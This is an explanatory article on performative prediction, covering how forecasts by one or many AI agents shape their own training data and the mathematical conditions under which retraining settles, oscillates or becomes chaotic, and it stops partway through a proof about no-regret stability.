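# Feedback loops when many AI agents act on forecasts that their own actions shape

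## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

In performative prediction, using a forecast changes the outcome or data it is about. A forecast of a share price can move the price because people and programs trade on it, and a forecast of heavy traffic can keep drivers off a road. A forecast of rain, by contrast, doesn't affect the rain. Economists have argued about forecasts that change outcomes since the 1920s. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve by fitting data, began studying them under the name "performative prediction" in 2020.

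The effect of forecasts on what they forecast matters for AI agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions with little human direction, because these agents increasingly forecast prices, demand, traffic or risk and then act on their forecasts. Their developers later train them on the outcomes. When many agents do this in one market or on one road network, each agent's training data come partly from the actions of all the others, and the system can stabilize, oscillate or undergo runaway change.

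### One turn of the loop

A model issues a forecast. People or programs act on it, and their actions change the outcome. The developers then retrain the model on data collected while it was in use, and the new version issues the next forecast.

A travel-time app can make its own forecast wrong when drivers follow it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the congested "fastest route" as a stock example. Suppose an app's past data support a forecast of 20 minutes on the ring road and 30 through the centre. Enough drivers take the ring road to fill it, and the trip takes 35 minutes. The model is then retrained on records of a slow ring road and a quiet centre, so it sends the next drivers through the centre.

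There is good evidence that advice from at least one very large app changes traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in ten US cities. For six months, Google Maps alternated between days of normal routing and days of routing that avoided about 100 congested road segments per city. The change altered the advice on fewer than 2% of observed trips, but median speeds rose by around 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the roads that gained or lost traffic. The experiment tested how advice affects traffic, but not what happens when the forecasting model is retrained on the changed traffic.

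Zillow's home value estimates affect the prices that it uses to make later estimates. The American property website publishes an automatic estimate, the Zestimate, of the market value of some 104 million homes. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, followed homes for sale in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. Better houses have both higher estimates and higher prices, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that estimates affect prices. The researchers therefore used three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and the estimates jumped although the houses had stayed the same. A 1% higher estimate before listing led sellers to ask 0.733% more. For a given asking price, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by a further 0.081%. Zillow then uses the asking and sale prices to estimate the values of the same house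 and comparable ones nearby.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that no public economic forecast could come true, because publication changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that one could, using the case of prices. Herbert Simon made the argument the same year for elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, illustrate the argument with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side. The diagonal marks every point where the two agree. An unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true after publication. The argument requires only that outcomes stay within bounds and respond to the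 forecast without jumps.

It proves that such a forecast exists but gives no way of finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster would have to know the market's entire response, including how far people believe the forecast. Existence is also less certain than the drawing suggests. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gave an efficient procedure for finding randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average however people respond, even if their response jumps. He also showed that such forecasts can meet this standard perfectly and still explain none of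 the variation in outcomes. Developers commonly take the cruder approach of publishing a forecast, observing what happens and refitting the model.

### The loop as arithmetic

One equation is enough to show what that practice can do. Let

outcome = 50 + s × forecast

and let retraining be as simple as possible, so that the next forecast equals the last outcome. The 50 stands for everything that the forecast leaves untouched, and s is the number of units by which the outcome moves when the forecast rises by one. The first forecast is 60. Only s differs between the rows below.

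| s | Successive forecasts | Forecast that would come true | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60, 80, 90, 95, 97.5, 98.8 | 100 | settles |
| 1.2 | 60, 122, 196, 286, 393, 521 | −250 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 60, 20, 40, 30, 35, 32.5 | 33.3 | settles with swings |
| −1.2 | 60, −22, 76, −42, 100, −70 | 22.7 | growing swings |

With s = 0.5, the forecast of 60 produces an outcome of 80, the forecast of 80 produces 90, and the numbers climb towards 100, where 50 + 0.5 × 100 gives back 100. With s = −0.5 they close in on 33.3 from alternate sides. (No road has a travel time of −22 minutes. The figures in the last row are best read as points on an index, or as a warning that something outside the formula, such as an empty road or a full one, will have to stop the swing.)

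The algebra is short. Call the forecast that comes true f*. It satisfies f* = 50 + s × f*, which gives f* = 50/(1 − s). Subtract that equation from any other turn of the loop and the 50 cancels:

next forecast − f* = s × (last forecast − f*)

Each turn therefore multiplies the distance from f* by s. At s = 0.5, a distance of 40 becomes 20, then 10, then 5. At s = 1.2, the correct forecast is −250, but a forecaster who starts at 60 is 310 units away from it, then 372, then 446. The 1954 argument concerned whether f* exists, and retraining can move forecasts away from f* even when it does. At s = 1, the forecasts rise by 50 every turn and none ever comes true. The pencil drawing excludes this case only because its outcomes have to stay inside the square. At s = −1, the forecasts alternate between 60 and −10 indefinitely.

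The gain of a loop is how far a change of one unit in the forecasts moves the next forecasts after one full turn. Here the gain is the multiplier s, because retraining copies the outcome unchanged. The loop settles if the gain is between −1 and 1, approaching its final value from one side if the gain is positive and alternating between sides if it is negative. A loop is self-fulfilling, or has positive feedback, when a higher forecast raises the outcome, and self-defeating, or has negative feedback, when a higher forecast lowers it. These labels don't indicate whether a forecast is accurate. The self-defeating loop in the third row has a forecast that comes true, 33.3, while the first forecast of 60 in a self-fulfilling loop was wrong by 20.

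The sign of s also affects how much a forecaster can learn from the latest error. The gap between outcome and forecast always equals (1 − s) times the forecast's distance from f*, the value where the loop comes to rest. In a strongly self-fulfilling loop, the outcome follows the forecast, so the error is only a small fraction of that distance. For example, when s = 0.9 and f* is 500, a forecast of 60 leads to an outcome of 104, and the error is 44 even though the forecast is 440 away from f*. When s = −0.9 and f* is near 26, the same forecast leads to an outcome of −4, and the error of 64 overstates a distance of about 34.

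Whether a forecast helps to fulfil or defeat itself depends on how people act on it. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite, and treats a bank run as the pure case of trackers and a traffic jam as the pure case of hermits. A forecast of high prices can either fulfil or defeat itself. Buyers who hope to resell bid the price up if they act on the forecast, while farmers who act on it plant more, and the harvest brings the price down.

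Zillow's loop is self-fulfilling, and its gain appears to be well below one. When Fu and colleagues fed their measured effects into a simulation, disturbances faded, mainly because each stage passed on less than it received and partly because the algorithm averages over comparable homes, where errors cancel. They found the same pattern in real sales. After the national emergency of March 2020 pushed prices above trend in some neighbourhoods and below it in others, the gaps closed within a few months. These results are reassuring, but they cover one algorithm in three cities where human buyers and sellers set every price, and they don't measure the gain in a market where programs set the prices.

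*Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) models two identical roads and a stream of drivers who usually choose the road with the shorter reported travel time. With up-to-date reports, the two roads quickly balance. With reports four time units old, a unit being the time it takes to drive one empty road, traffic swings from road to road but the swings die out. At eight units the swings grow until one road jams, every new driver diverts to the other, and that one jams as well. The drivers are no more sensitive to travel times in the last case than in the first. But with older reports, they take longer to stop choosing a road that is no longer faster, so more cars pile up before the reports correct them, and the correction is larger. The arithmetic above doesn't show this effect because every turn there takes exactly one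 step, but in a real loop a longer delay can have the same effect as a larger s.

### Stable models and optimal models

Real models issue many forecasts at once and receive many data points in return, so a single s cannot describe their effect. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the machine-learning field of that name by replacing the equation for the outcome with a more general object, the distribution map. This map, written D(θ), links the model in use to the data the world then produces, where θ (theta) is the list of numbers that fixes the model. In the arithmetic example, θ is the forecast itself and D(θ) is the single value 50 + sθ.

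The map can include changes to a model's inputs as well as to outcomes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model of school success counts the books in a household. The basic map does not account for history, so using the same model twice must produce the same data both times. That assumption fails when a road is still jammed from the morning, and researchers have since extended the theory to settings where past conditions affect the data.

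Two different standards for a good model now come apart. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error once its own effect on the data counts. Write Loss(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D, "loss" being the usual word for the quantity that training tries to make small. Then

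stable: θ_S is the θ that minimises Loss(θ, D(θ_S))

optimal: θ_O is the θ that minimises Loss(θ, D(θ))

The condition for stability compares models on fixed data, while the condition for optimality lets the data change with each model. A developer can therefore check stability easily by collecting data, refitting the model and seeing whether anything changes. Optimality is hard to check because the developer has data from only one model and can learn little from them about what would happen under another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe.

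In the arithmetic example the two standards agree, because at s = 0.5 the forecast of 100 has no error and no other forecast can do better. They differ when some uncertainty remains that no forecast can remove. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and a similar example works for share prices. Suppose a share rises on 70% of days after a good signal and on 30% of days after a bad one. Publishing a forecast shifts the true chance of a rise by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50%, upwards if the forecast is above 50% and downwards if it is below. After a good signal the stable forecast is 75%, because publishing it adds 5 points to the original 70%. This forecast matches the true chance exactly, and its average squared error is 0.1875.

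The optimal forecast is 83.3%. The share then rises on only 76.7% of those days, so the forecast is more than 6 points too high, but its average squared error of 0.1833 is lower than that of the 75% forecast. The higher forecast pushes the chance of a rise further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict and reduces the error by more than this gap adds. A developer who deployed this model and retrained it on the results would lower the forecast to 76.7%. Further rounds of ordinary retraining would lower it to 75.3% and then toward 75%, away from the optimum.

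Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways a forecaster can achieve low error, which they call learning and steering. Learning fits the forecast to the world as it is, while steering changes the world so that it is easier to forecast. In this literature, "optimal" refers only to the forecaster's loss, so a market that someone has made predictable may serve its other participants badly.

Settling for stability adds very little loss in the share example, but in other cases the added loss can be arbitrarily large. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs an abstract case that can naturally be read as trading. Let θ be the size of a position, between −10 and 10, and let the position itself move the price by 0.8θ. The trader's loss is the holding cost, θ²/2, minus the profit, which is θ times the price move. A trader who takes the last price move as given does best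 with a position equal to that move, so each retraining multiplies the position by 0.8 and the positions shrink to zero, the only stable point. But a trader who counts the effect of the position on the price has a loss of 0.5θ² − 0.8θ², or −0.3θ². This loss is −30 at either end of the range and rises to its maximum, zero, at the stable point, so retraining converges on the worst position available.

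Perdomo and colleagues had already proved an upper bound on the distance between stable and optimal models. The bound shrinks as the model's influence on the data weakens. In the trading case the bound is 16, but every permitted position is within 10 of zero, so the bound rules nothing out. Their result is informative when the influence is weak, but Miller and colleagues show that it can guarantee little when the influence is stronger, even for a loop that settles.

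### The threshold for one learner

Suppose a single developer retrains a single model, each time to the exact best fit for the data that the previous version produced. The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which this process settles. It involves three constants, and the condition is

εβ/γ < 1

When this condition holds, there is exactly one stable model. Retraining converges to it from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ.

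The constant ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most the data can move when the model moves by one unit. An app that few drivers follow has a small ε. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance to measure how far apart two sets of data are. If each set were a heap of soil, this distance would be the least work, measured as soil times distance carried, needed to reshape one heap into the other.

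The other two constants describe the loss, which can be pictured as a bowl over the possible models, with the best fit at the bottom. β (beta) is the most that the bowl's slope at any given model can change when the data move by one unit. γ (gamma) is the bowl's minimum curvature, where curvature is how quickly its sides steepen. Mathematicians call a loss strongly convex when this minimum is above zero.

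If the model changes by one unit, the data change by at most ε, which changes the slope of the bowl by at most εβ. The bottom of the bowl moves to where the slope is zero again. Because the slope rises by at least γ for every unit travelled, the bottom moves by at most εβ/γ. The next model sits at this new bottom, so the gain is at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below one, each trip around the loop brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed proportion. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the loop then has exactly one resting point and reaches it from any starting model in the limit.

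The arithmetic example is a special case. With squared error, (outcome − forecast)², the slope changes by 2 for each unit of either outcome or forecast, so β and γ are equal and cancel, leaving ε, the absolute value of s. Perdomo and colleagues use the same equation, with 1 in place of 50, to show that the threshold cannot be any looser. At ε = 1 no stable forecast exists, and above 1 the forecasts grow without bound. Because ε is a distance, it has no sign, so the theorem applies equally to s = 0.5 and s = −0.5. It guarantees that both loops settle but does not describe the swings.

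Without the curvature requirement, repeated retraining may never settle, as Perdomo and colleagues show in their proof of the theorem's limits. They take a loss with no curvature, whose graph is a sloping straight line, over models between −1 and 1. The best fit is therefore always at one end of the range. However weakly the model influences the data, each retraining reverses the slope, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever. As γ falls towards zero, εβ/γ grows without limit, even for a forecast that hardly anyone acts on.

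Settling can also take a long time. Reducing a distance of 40 units to below 1 takes 6 rounds at a gain of 0.5, 36 at 0.9, and 368 at 0.99. At a gain of 0.99, a developer who retrains weekly would wait about seven years, and the roads or the market would change for other reasons in that time.

Since ε, β and γ are worst cases over all models and all data, the true gain near the resting point may be much smaller than their product. Above the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds. A single stable model may not exist or, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, may be impossible to compute efficiently. Perdomo and colleagues tested both regimes on simulated loan applicants, drawn from a public credit-scoring dataset, who could alter their records to look safer. In a version with two alterable features, retraining settled close to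 the optimum when applicants responded weakly but oscillated without settling when they responded strongly.

Developers choose the loss, and with it β and γ. They have much less control over ε, which depends on how many people or programs act on the forecast and how strongly they react. They have even less control when their forecast is one of several. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rival mapping apps whose forecasts jointly shape the travel times they all record, so each app's data depend on the other apps' models as well as its own.

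## Many learners in one environment

When several developers retrain at once, the distribution map takes all their models as input. A learner is a model together with whoever retrains it. Narang and colleagues list the models of all n learners as x = (x₁, …, x_n) and write D_i(x) for the data that learner i receives. Learners may all receive the same data, as rival mapping apps do, or different data, as universities do because each sees only its own applications. A university's data can still depend on other universities' models, because applicants write their applications with several universities in mind.

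In each round of retraining, every learner fits its model to the data that the current models jointly produced, and then all the learners deploy their new models at the same time. A set of models is a performatively stable equilibrium if another round would change none of them.

### One threshold for the whole group

The condition under which a group settles resembles the one for a single learner, but the letters change. In the multiplayer paper, α (alpha) is the minimum curvature of the losses, which Perdomo and colleagues called γ. The letter γ_i now stands for the sensitivity of learner i's data, the most those data can move when the list of models moves by one unit. β_i is the old β for learner i: how strongly the slope of its loss responds to the data. Narang and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

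ρ = √[(β₁γ₁/α)² + … + (β_nγ_n/α)²] < 1

There is then exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round multiplies the group's distance from it by at most ρ (rho).

The proof follows the single-learner argument, with all the learners' models combined into one vector. If two such vectors are a distance d apart, learner i's data differ by at most γ_i d between them, and the gradient of its loss differs by at most β_iγ_i d. The combined change in the n gradients then has length at most d√(Σ(β_iγ_i)²). Since every loss has curvature at least α, the best-fitting models together move by at most this bound divided by α, which is ρd. Retraining is therefore a contraction when ρ < 1, and by Banach's theorem, it has exactly one fixed point.

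A small example shows what the sum can do. Let n identical forecasters predict one outcome with squared error, and let

outcome = 50 + 0.1 × (sum of all forecasts)

If all n forecasts each rise by one unit, the outcome rises by 0.1n. The list of forecasts moves a Euclidean distance of √n, so the sensitivity is 0.1n/√n = 0.1√n. With squared error, β and α cancel, and ρ = √(n × (0.1√n)²) = 0.1n.

| Forecasters | Gain | Common forecast that would come true | Successive forecasts from 60 |
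|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 55.6 | 60, 56, 55.6, 55.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 60, 80, 90, 95 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 500 | 60, 104, 144, 179 |
| 10 | 1 | none | 60, 110, 160, 210 |
| 12 | 1.2 | −250 | 60, 122, 196, 286 |

Ten forecasters mark the border between a stable loop and an unstable one. A developer who tested any of these forecasters alone would see its error shrink by nine-tenths in every round and would have no reason to worry. The tenth forecaster is built exactly like the first, but it joins nine others, a number its developer may not know and cannot control.

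In this example ρ equals the true gain, because every forecaster pushes the outcome the same way. In other cases ρ can far exceed the true gain. Suppose ten forecasters raise the outcome by 0.1 per unit and another ten lower it by the same amount. Then ρ is 2, but after one round all twenty hold the same forecast, their effects cancel, and the outcome stays at 50.

Most developers use gradient descent, adjusting a model slightly in the direction that reduces the latest error instead of refitting it from scratch each time. For single gradient steps of one particular size, Narang and colleagues prove convergence only when ρ is below 1/(2 + √2), or about 0.29, which would allow two of these forecasters but not three. That figure reflects the step size and the method of proof more than an actual limit on convergence. In the forecasting example, a step of that size is the same as a full refit,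 which works for up to nine forecasters. They also show that smaller steps, taken on random samples of data, bring the models close to the stable equilibrium for every ρ below one.

### Who affects whom

Two groups with the same ρ can behave very differently because a single number doesn't show whose model affects whose data. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by placing the learners on a network where, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, only connected learners influence each other. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, extend the idea to general losses that meet the curvature requirement. They replace ρ with a reflexivity matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the most that a one-unit change in learner j's model can move learner i's best fit. Retraining settles if the matrix's spectral radius is below one. The spectral radius is the factor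 by which a disturbance grows per round in the long run when every effect in the matrix is at full strength.

For squared-error losses with simple linear effects, the new test is never stricter than the old one and is often looser. In a ring of 25 learners, each affected only by its neighbour with a strength of 0.5, the old constant is 0.5 × √25 = 2.5, so the old test guarantees nothing. The spectral radius is 0.5, which is below 1, so the ring passes the new test. For the identical forecasters above, both tests give 0.1n and the limit stays at ten, because everyone affects everyone equally.

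Errors can grow at first even when the spectral radius is low. Suppose A's forecast moves B's data by five units for each unit, B's moves C's data in the same way, and nothing comes back to A. There is no loop, so the spectral radius is zero. Yet an error of 1 in A's model becomes an error of 5 in B's and then 25 in C's before it disappears, and anyone trading on C's forecasts in the second round is exposed to that larger error.

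The outcome is less clear when the spectral radius is above one. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems just past this threshold in which no learning method can do well for a time. Each system is in one of two hidden states that require very different models, and noise in the data makes the states hard to distinguish. At a spectral radius of 1.01, every method accumulates excess loss in proportion to time for about the first 50 rounds. Pooling everyone's data would not help, since the proof holds even when each learner sees everything the others see. But the noise is part of the construction, and Mahrous and Di Pietro say explicitly that failing the test doesn't show that a given system is unstable. The twenty forecasters whose effects cancel fail the test without being unstable, because the table holds only the sizes of effects and not their signs.

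The table is also hard to fill in because its entries can't be read directly from ordinary logs. Each entry describes how one learner's fit would have changed if another learner had deployed something else, and outside shocks often affect both learners at once.

### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

At a stable equilibrium, each learner's model is the best one for the data it receives. At a Nash equilibrium, each learner's model is the best one given the other learners' models, including the effect of its own model on the data. With only one learner, a Nash equilibrium is a performatively optimal model.

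Narang and colleagues separate the two with one line of calculus. The slope of learner i's true loss, as it changes its own model, has two parts:

slope = P_i + Q_i

P_i is the slope of learner i's loss with the data held fixed. Q_i is the change in loss caused by the model's effect on the data, which ordinary retraining does not take into account. A stable equilibrium has P_i = 0 for every learner, while a Nash equilibrium has P_i + Q_i = 0.

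For example, suppose two farms each forecast the price of a crop and plant accordingly. Let the price be 21 − 0.25 × (total output), and let a farm's cost be half the square of its output x, so its loss is x²/2 − price × x. Then P is x − price, and Q is 0.25x. Farms that take the forecast price as given plant until output equals price. Their loop has a gain of −0.5 and settles with each farm producing 14 at a price of 14 and earning 98. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 12 at a price of 15 and earns 108, with P equal to −3 and Q equal to 3. If they colluded, each would produce 10.5 and earn 110.25.

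The farms do worst at the stable equilibrium, but their customers do best there, with the most crop at the lowest price.

If the same market is divided among 100 farms, each with a fiftieth of the old effect on the price, the gain is still −0.5 because the farms together move the price as much as before. But the Nash output is now 13.95, almost the same as the stable output of 14. A farm this small gains almost nothing by modelling its own effect, however large the group's effect is, so better-informed learners would not by themselves fix a loop with many small participants.

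For a more realistic comparison, Narang and colleagues simulated competition between Uber and Lyft at eleven locations in Boston. They took the starting demand from real ride records, sorted by price into five-dollar bins, and their main results concern the ten-dollar bin. Each platform chose how far to price above or below ten dollars at each location. A platform's demand fell when it raised its own price and rose when its rival did. The researchers assumed these responses rather than measuring them. In their model, a 50% price rise cuts demand by 75%, and a price at one location has no effect at another.

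They first ran the learning methods from twenty random starting points, and the methods approached the equilibria as the theory predicts. They then divided the platforms' joint loss at each equilibrium by the joint loss at the prices that are best for the two platforms together. The ratio was 0.899 at the Nash equilibrium and 0.829 at the stable equilibrium. Loss here is mostly negative revenue, so the platforms got roughly 90% and 83% of the best joint result. They lost only about 7 percentage points by ignoring their own effects on demand. These figures depend on an assumed demand rule, and how the two equilibria compare in general is an open question.

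In a further run, when one platform ignored all of these effects, the platform that modelled them earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. When a platform modelled its own effect but overlooked its competitor's, both earned less than they would have at the Nash equilibrium.

### Chaos above a carrying capacity

The thresholds so far say when retraining settles and leave open what happens otherwise. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, gave an answer for one family of models. All learners forecast the same outcome, and

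outcome = baseline − (λ₁ × forecast 1 + … + λ_n × forecast n) + noise

λ_i (lambda) is the influence of learner i. In the leading example, the learners are hedge funds and λ_i is fund i's capital. The collective influence, L, is the sum of all the λ_i. The minus sign makes this a self-defeating loop.

Each forecast is a weighted average of observed features, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. After each round, a learner multiplies every weight by a factor that is larger for features whose weight it should have raised, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again. The learning rate, η (eta), controls how much the factors differ.

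Piliouras and Yu prove that, for a given group of learners and under mild technical conditions, there is a learning rate small enough that the models converge to the stable point, which in this family also minimises the learners' total loss. They also prove, for a version with two features and any given learning rate shared by all the learners, that there is a level of collective influence above which the system is chaotic. They call this level the carrying capacity, the ecological term for the largest population an environment can support.

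Their simulation makes the transition easy to follow. The two features vary independently, with variances of 3 and 7, and the baseline is zero. All learners start with the same weights and so keep the same weights, which means one number describes the whole group: p, the weight on the feature with variance 3. Since the outcome moves against the forecasts, learners do best with the weighting that makes their forecasts vary least, and that gives a stable point of p = 0.7. The update is

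next p = p / [p + (1 − p) × e^(u(p − 0.7))], with u = 20η(1 + L)

At a learning rate of 0.05, u is simply 1 + L. Close to the stable point, the slope of this formula shows what one round does to a small deviation. The slope at 0.7 is 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 × u, so each round multiplies the deviation by

1 − 0.21(1 + L)

This multiplier is the loop's gain near the stable point. It reaches −1 when 1 + L = 2/0.21, or about 9.5, so the point stops attracting when the collective influence L reaches about 8.5.

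There is no visible break at L = 8.5, and the stable point still exists. At L = 10, the formula makes p alternate regularly between about 0.50 and 0.90. At L = 14, the value in the simulation, the multiplier is −2.15 and the regular alternation disappears. Starting from 0.2, the weight goes through 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34 and 0.99, and it doesn't settle into a recognisable cycle within the hundred rounds plotted. The forecasting error is similarly erratic. The erratic behaviour persisted when learners estimated the slope of the loss from small samples instead of knowing it exactly.

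If each learner has an influence of 0.1, as in the earlier example, up to 85 learners can settle near the stable point, but 86 cannot. This limit is well above the earlier limit of ten because of the learning rate. If the same learners refitted completely in every round, each round would multiply a deviation from 0.7 by −L, and the limit would again be ten.

It is easy to misread how the two results fit together. In the example, the stable point attracts as long as η(1 + L) is below about 0.48. Fix the group, and some small enough η satisfies this. Fix η, and some large enough group violates it. At a rate of 0.01 the limit rises from 8.5 to about 47, and at 0.001 to about 475, but there is always a limit. So a developer who tunes a learning rate until today's market is calm has learned little about a market with five times as many agents. (Whether slower learning makes a good remedy is a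 matter for the discussion of training restraints.)

"Chaos" here has Li and Yorke's meaning, which requires an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. The proof shows that a large enough L produces a cycle of length three, which by a 1975 theorem implies cycles of every length and chaos in this sense. It does not establish how large L must be, and it applies to learners that start with identical models and share one learning rate, an extreme form of similarity. Under this definition, the chaotic starting points can also be so rare that almost every path in practice ends in an ordinary cycle. The simulation usefully supplements the proof because it shows erratic paths from an unremarkable starting point.

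These results depend on the minus sign in the feedback. That sign fits drivers on crowded roads better than the hedge funds in the paper's own example, because funds that forecast a high price usually buy. With a plus sign, the multiplier at 0.7 becomes 1 + 4.2η(L − 1), which is greater than one for every positive learning rate whenever L exceeds one. Small steps stabilise a self-defeating loop because they stop learners from overshooting a point that the feedback pulls them towards. In a self-fulfilling loop with L above one, the feedback pushes learners away from the stable point, and small steps only slow their movement away from it.

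### Weaker assumptions about the data

The threshold theorems all assume that data respond smoothly to the models, and decisions with a cutoff violate this assumption. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast chance of graduating falls below some value, outcomes jump at that value. Farina and Perdomo recall a simple version of the problem, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 if it is higher. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no single stable forecast exists.

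Developers who don't know the distribution map cannot calculate β_i or γ_i. *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) replaces both with a single measure of sensitivity that learners can estimate as they retrain. After each round, a learner compares the slope of its loss on the new data with the slope on the old data, at the same model, and divides the difference by the distance the group's models have moved. Retraining converges if the curvature α exceeds the square root of the sum of the learners' squared sensitivities. With finite samples, the proof requires α to exceed twice that value. Where the curvature is too low, the paper's algorithm adds a penalty on large model parameters until the condition holds.

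The algorithm did much better than plain retraining in the tests. In a simulated oil market with 28 exporting countries, total revenue was about $618 billion with the algorithm and $85 billion with plain retraining. In a rerun of the Boston ride-share game with a different demand curve, the gap grew with the strength of the response, from $228,000 against $208,000 at the weakest setting to $215,000 against $50,000 at the strongest. Part of the oil result may have little to do with forecasting, because the penalty discourages exporters from straying far from their actual 2021 output, and that restraint keeps the price up by itself.

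The word "Arbitrary" in the title is also too broad. The proof requires the sensitivity to be finite over the whole region that the models pass through, and it isn't finite at a jump. In the zero-or-one example, if plain retraining started from a forecast of 1, the algorithm would record a sensitivity of 2 and add its penalty. The forecast would then settle at about 0.48 while the outcome is 1, an error of about half.

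Another approach avoids the need for smoothness by letting learners randomise. Farina and Perdomo show that no-regret learning yields a stable mixture of models for any distribution map, whether there is one learner or many. The next section examines how useful that guarantee is.

The problem is harder when agents act over many steps, because their behaviour changes the situations they will meet as well as the outcomes. The usual framework for such agents is reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its rule for choosing actions (its policy) through trial and reward. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025) studied a favourable class of these problems. In a potential game, a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its own policy alone, so agents that each pursue their own reward are in effect increasing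 the same function. They showed that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the policies, and that agents learning independently get close to one, with the remaining gap depending on the strength of the feedback.

Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studied whether policies can still be stable without a limit on how sensitive the environment is to them. Some mixture of policies is always locally stable, meaning that no agent expects to gain from a slight change of policy, whatever the structure of the game and even if the environment responds in jumps. Global stability, in which no agent expects to gain from a change of any size, can fail for every mixture. The local test weights each situation by how often the current policies lead to it, so a bad choice in a rarely reached situation barely counts, even though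 a quite different policy might reach that situation all the time.

With many agents, Mandal recovers global stability only approximately, and only in potential games, where one shared function tracks each agent's gain from switching policy. However long the agents train, an agent can still gain something by switching. The bound on that gain rises with the shared function's sensitivity to the agents' policies and, other things being equal, with the square root of the number of agents.

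## What a stability guarantee does and does not promise

Few developers could check whether their systems meet the thresholds described so far, because few can measure how a market or a road network responds to their models. Farina and Perdomo's no-regret guarantee needs no threshold, and they conclude that common algorithms such as gradient descent are "naturally stabilizing and prevent runaway feedback loops". Their theorem is correct, but it uses a weaker sense of "stable" than the threshold results do. A system can be stable in this sense while its outcomes swing forever or rise to their upper limit.

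### Above the threshold

When a model's influence is too strong to meet the one-learner condition, εβ/γ < 1, a single stable model may not exist if the data jump at a cutoff. If the data respond smoothly and the model's parameters stay within fixed limits, a stable model always exists, but it can be hard to find. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete.

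Every problem in the class PPAD is guaranteed to have a solution, but the reason it has one gives little help in finding it. Solving one is like starting at one end of a path in an enormous network of separate one-way paths and closed loops, and looking for another end. The path must have another end, but the only general way to find it is to follow the path, which may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game. No fast method is known for any PPAD-complete problem.

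The proof restates a hard problem as a retraining problem. A rule T turns each list of parameters x into another list, and the hard problem is to find an x that T leaves unchanged. In the retraining version, the world responds to model x with data whose best fit lies a small fraction of the way from x towards T(x). A model is then stable exactly when T leaves it unchanged, so anyone who could find stable models could solve the hard problem. Because each retraining moves the model only slightly, εβ/γ is barely above one. For a tolerance of 0.001, finding a stable model is already hard when εβ/γ is about 1.07, even with squared error and data that shift linearly with the model. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved, without relying on any unproved assumption about computation, that any method that learns about the world only by retraining can need a number of rounds exponential in the number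 of parameters.

These are worst cases. In the arithmetic loop with s = 1.2, two observations are enough to determine the straight line and solve for the forecast of −250. The difficulty comes from many parameters that affect one another, each with its own limits. Still, a developer whose loop is just above the threshold can't count on a cleverer search to find the stable model that retraining misses.

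### Stability on average

Farina and Perdomo avoid the obstacle by asking for a mixture instead of a single model. A mixture is a set of models with a probability attached to each. The developer draws one model at random for each forecast, and people respond to the forecast they receive. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced.

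The theorem connects this idea to regret. Suppose a learner deploys models θ₁ to θ_T over T rounds. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed model on the same data. In no-regret learning, regret divided by T shrinks to zero as T grows. Farina and Perdomo prove that the mixture giving equal weight to all T models is stable to within regret divided by T. The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed model, θ′.

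1. The mixture's average loss is the average of Loss(θ_t, D(θ_t)) over the rounds. On the same data, the rival's is the average of Loss(θ′, D(θ_t)). Stability requires the first to exceed the second by very little.
2. Both are expectations over all the data that a model might have produced. Replace them with the losses on the data point z_t that actually arrived in each round.
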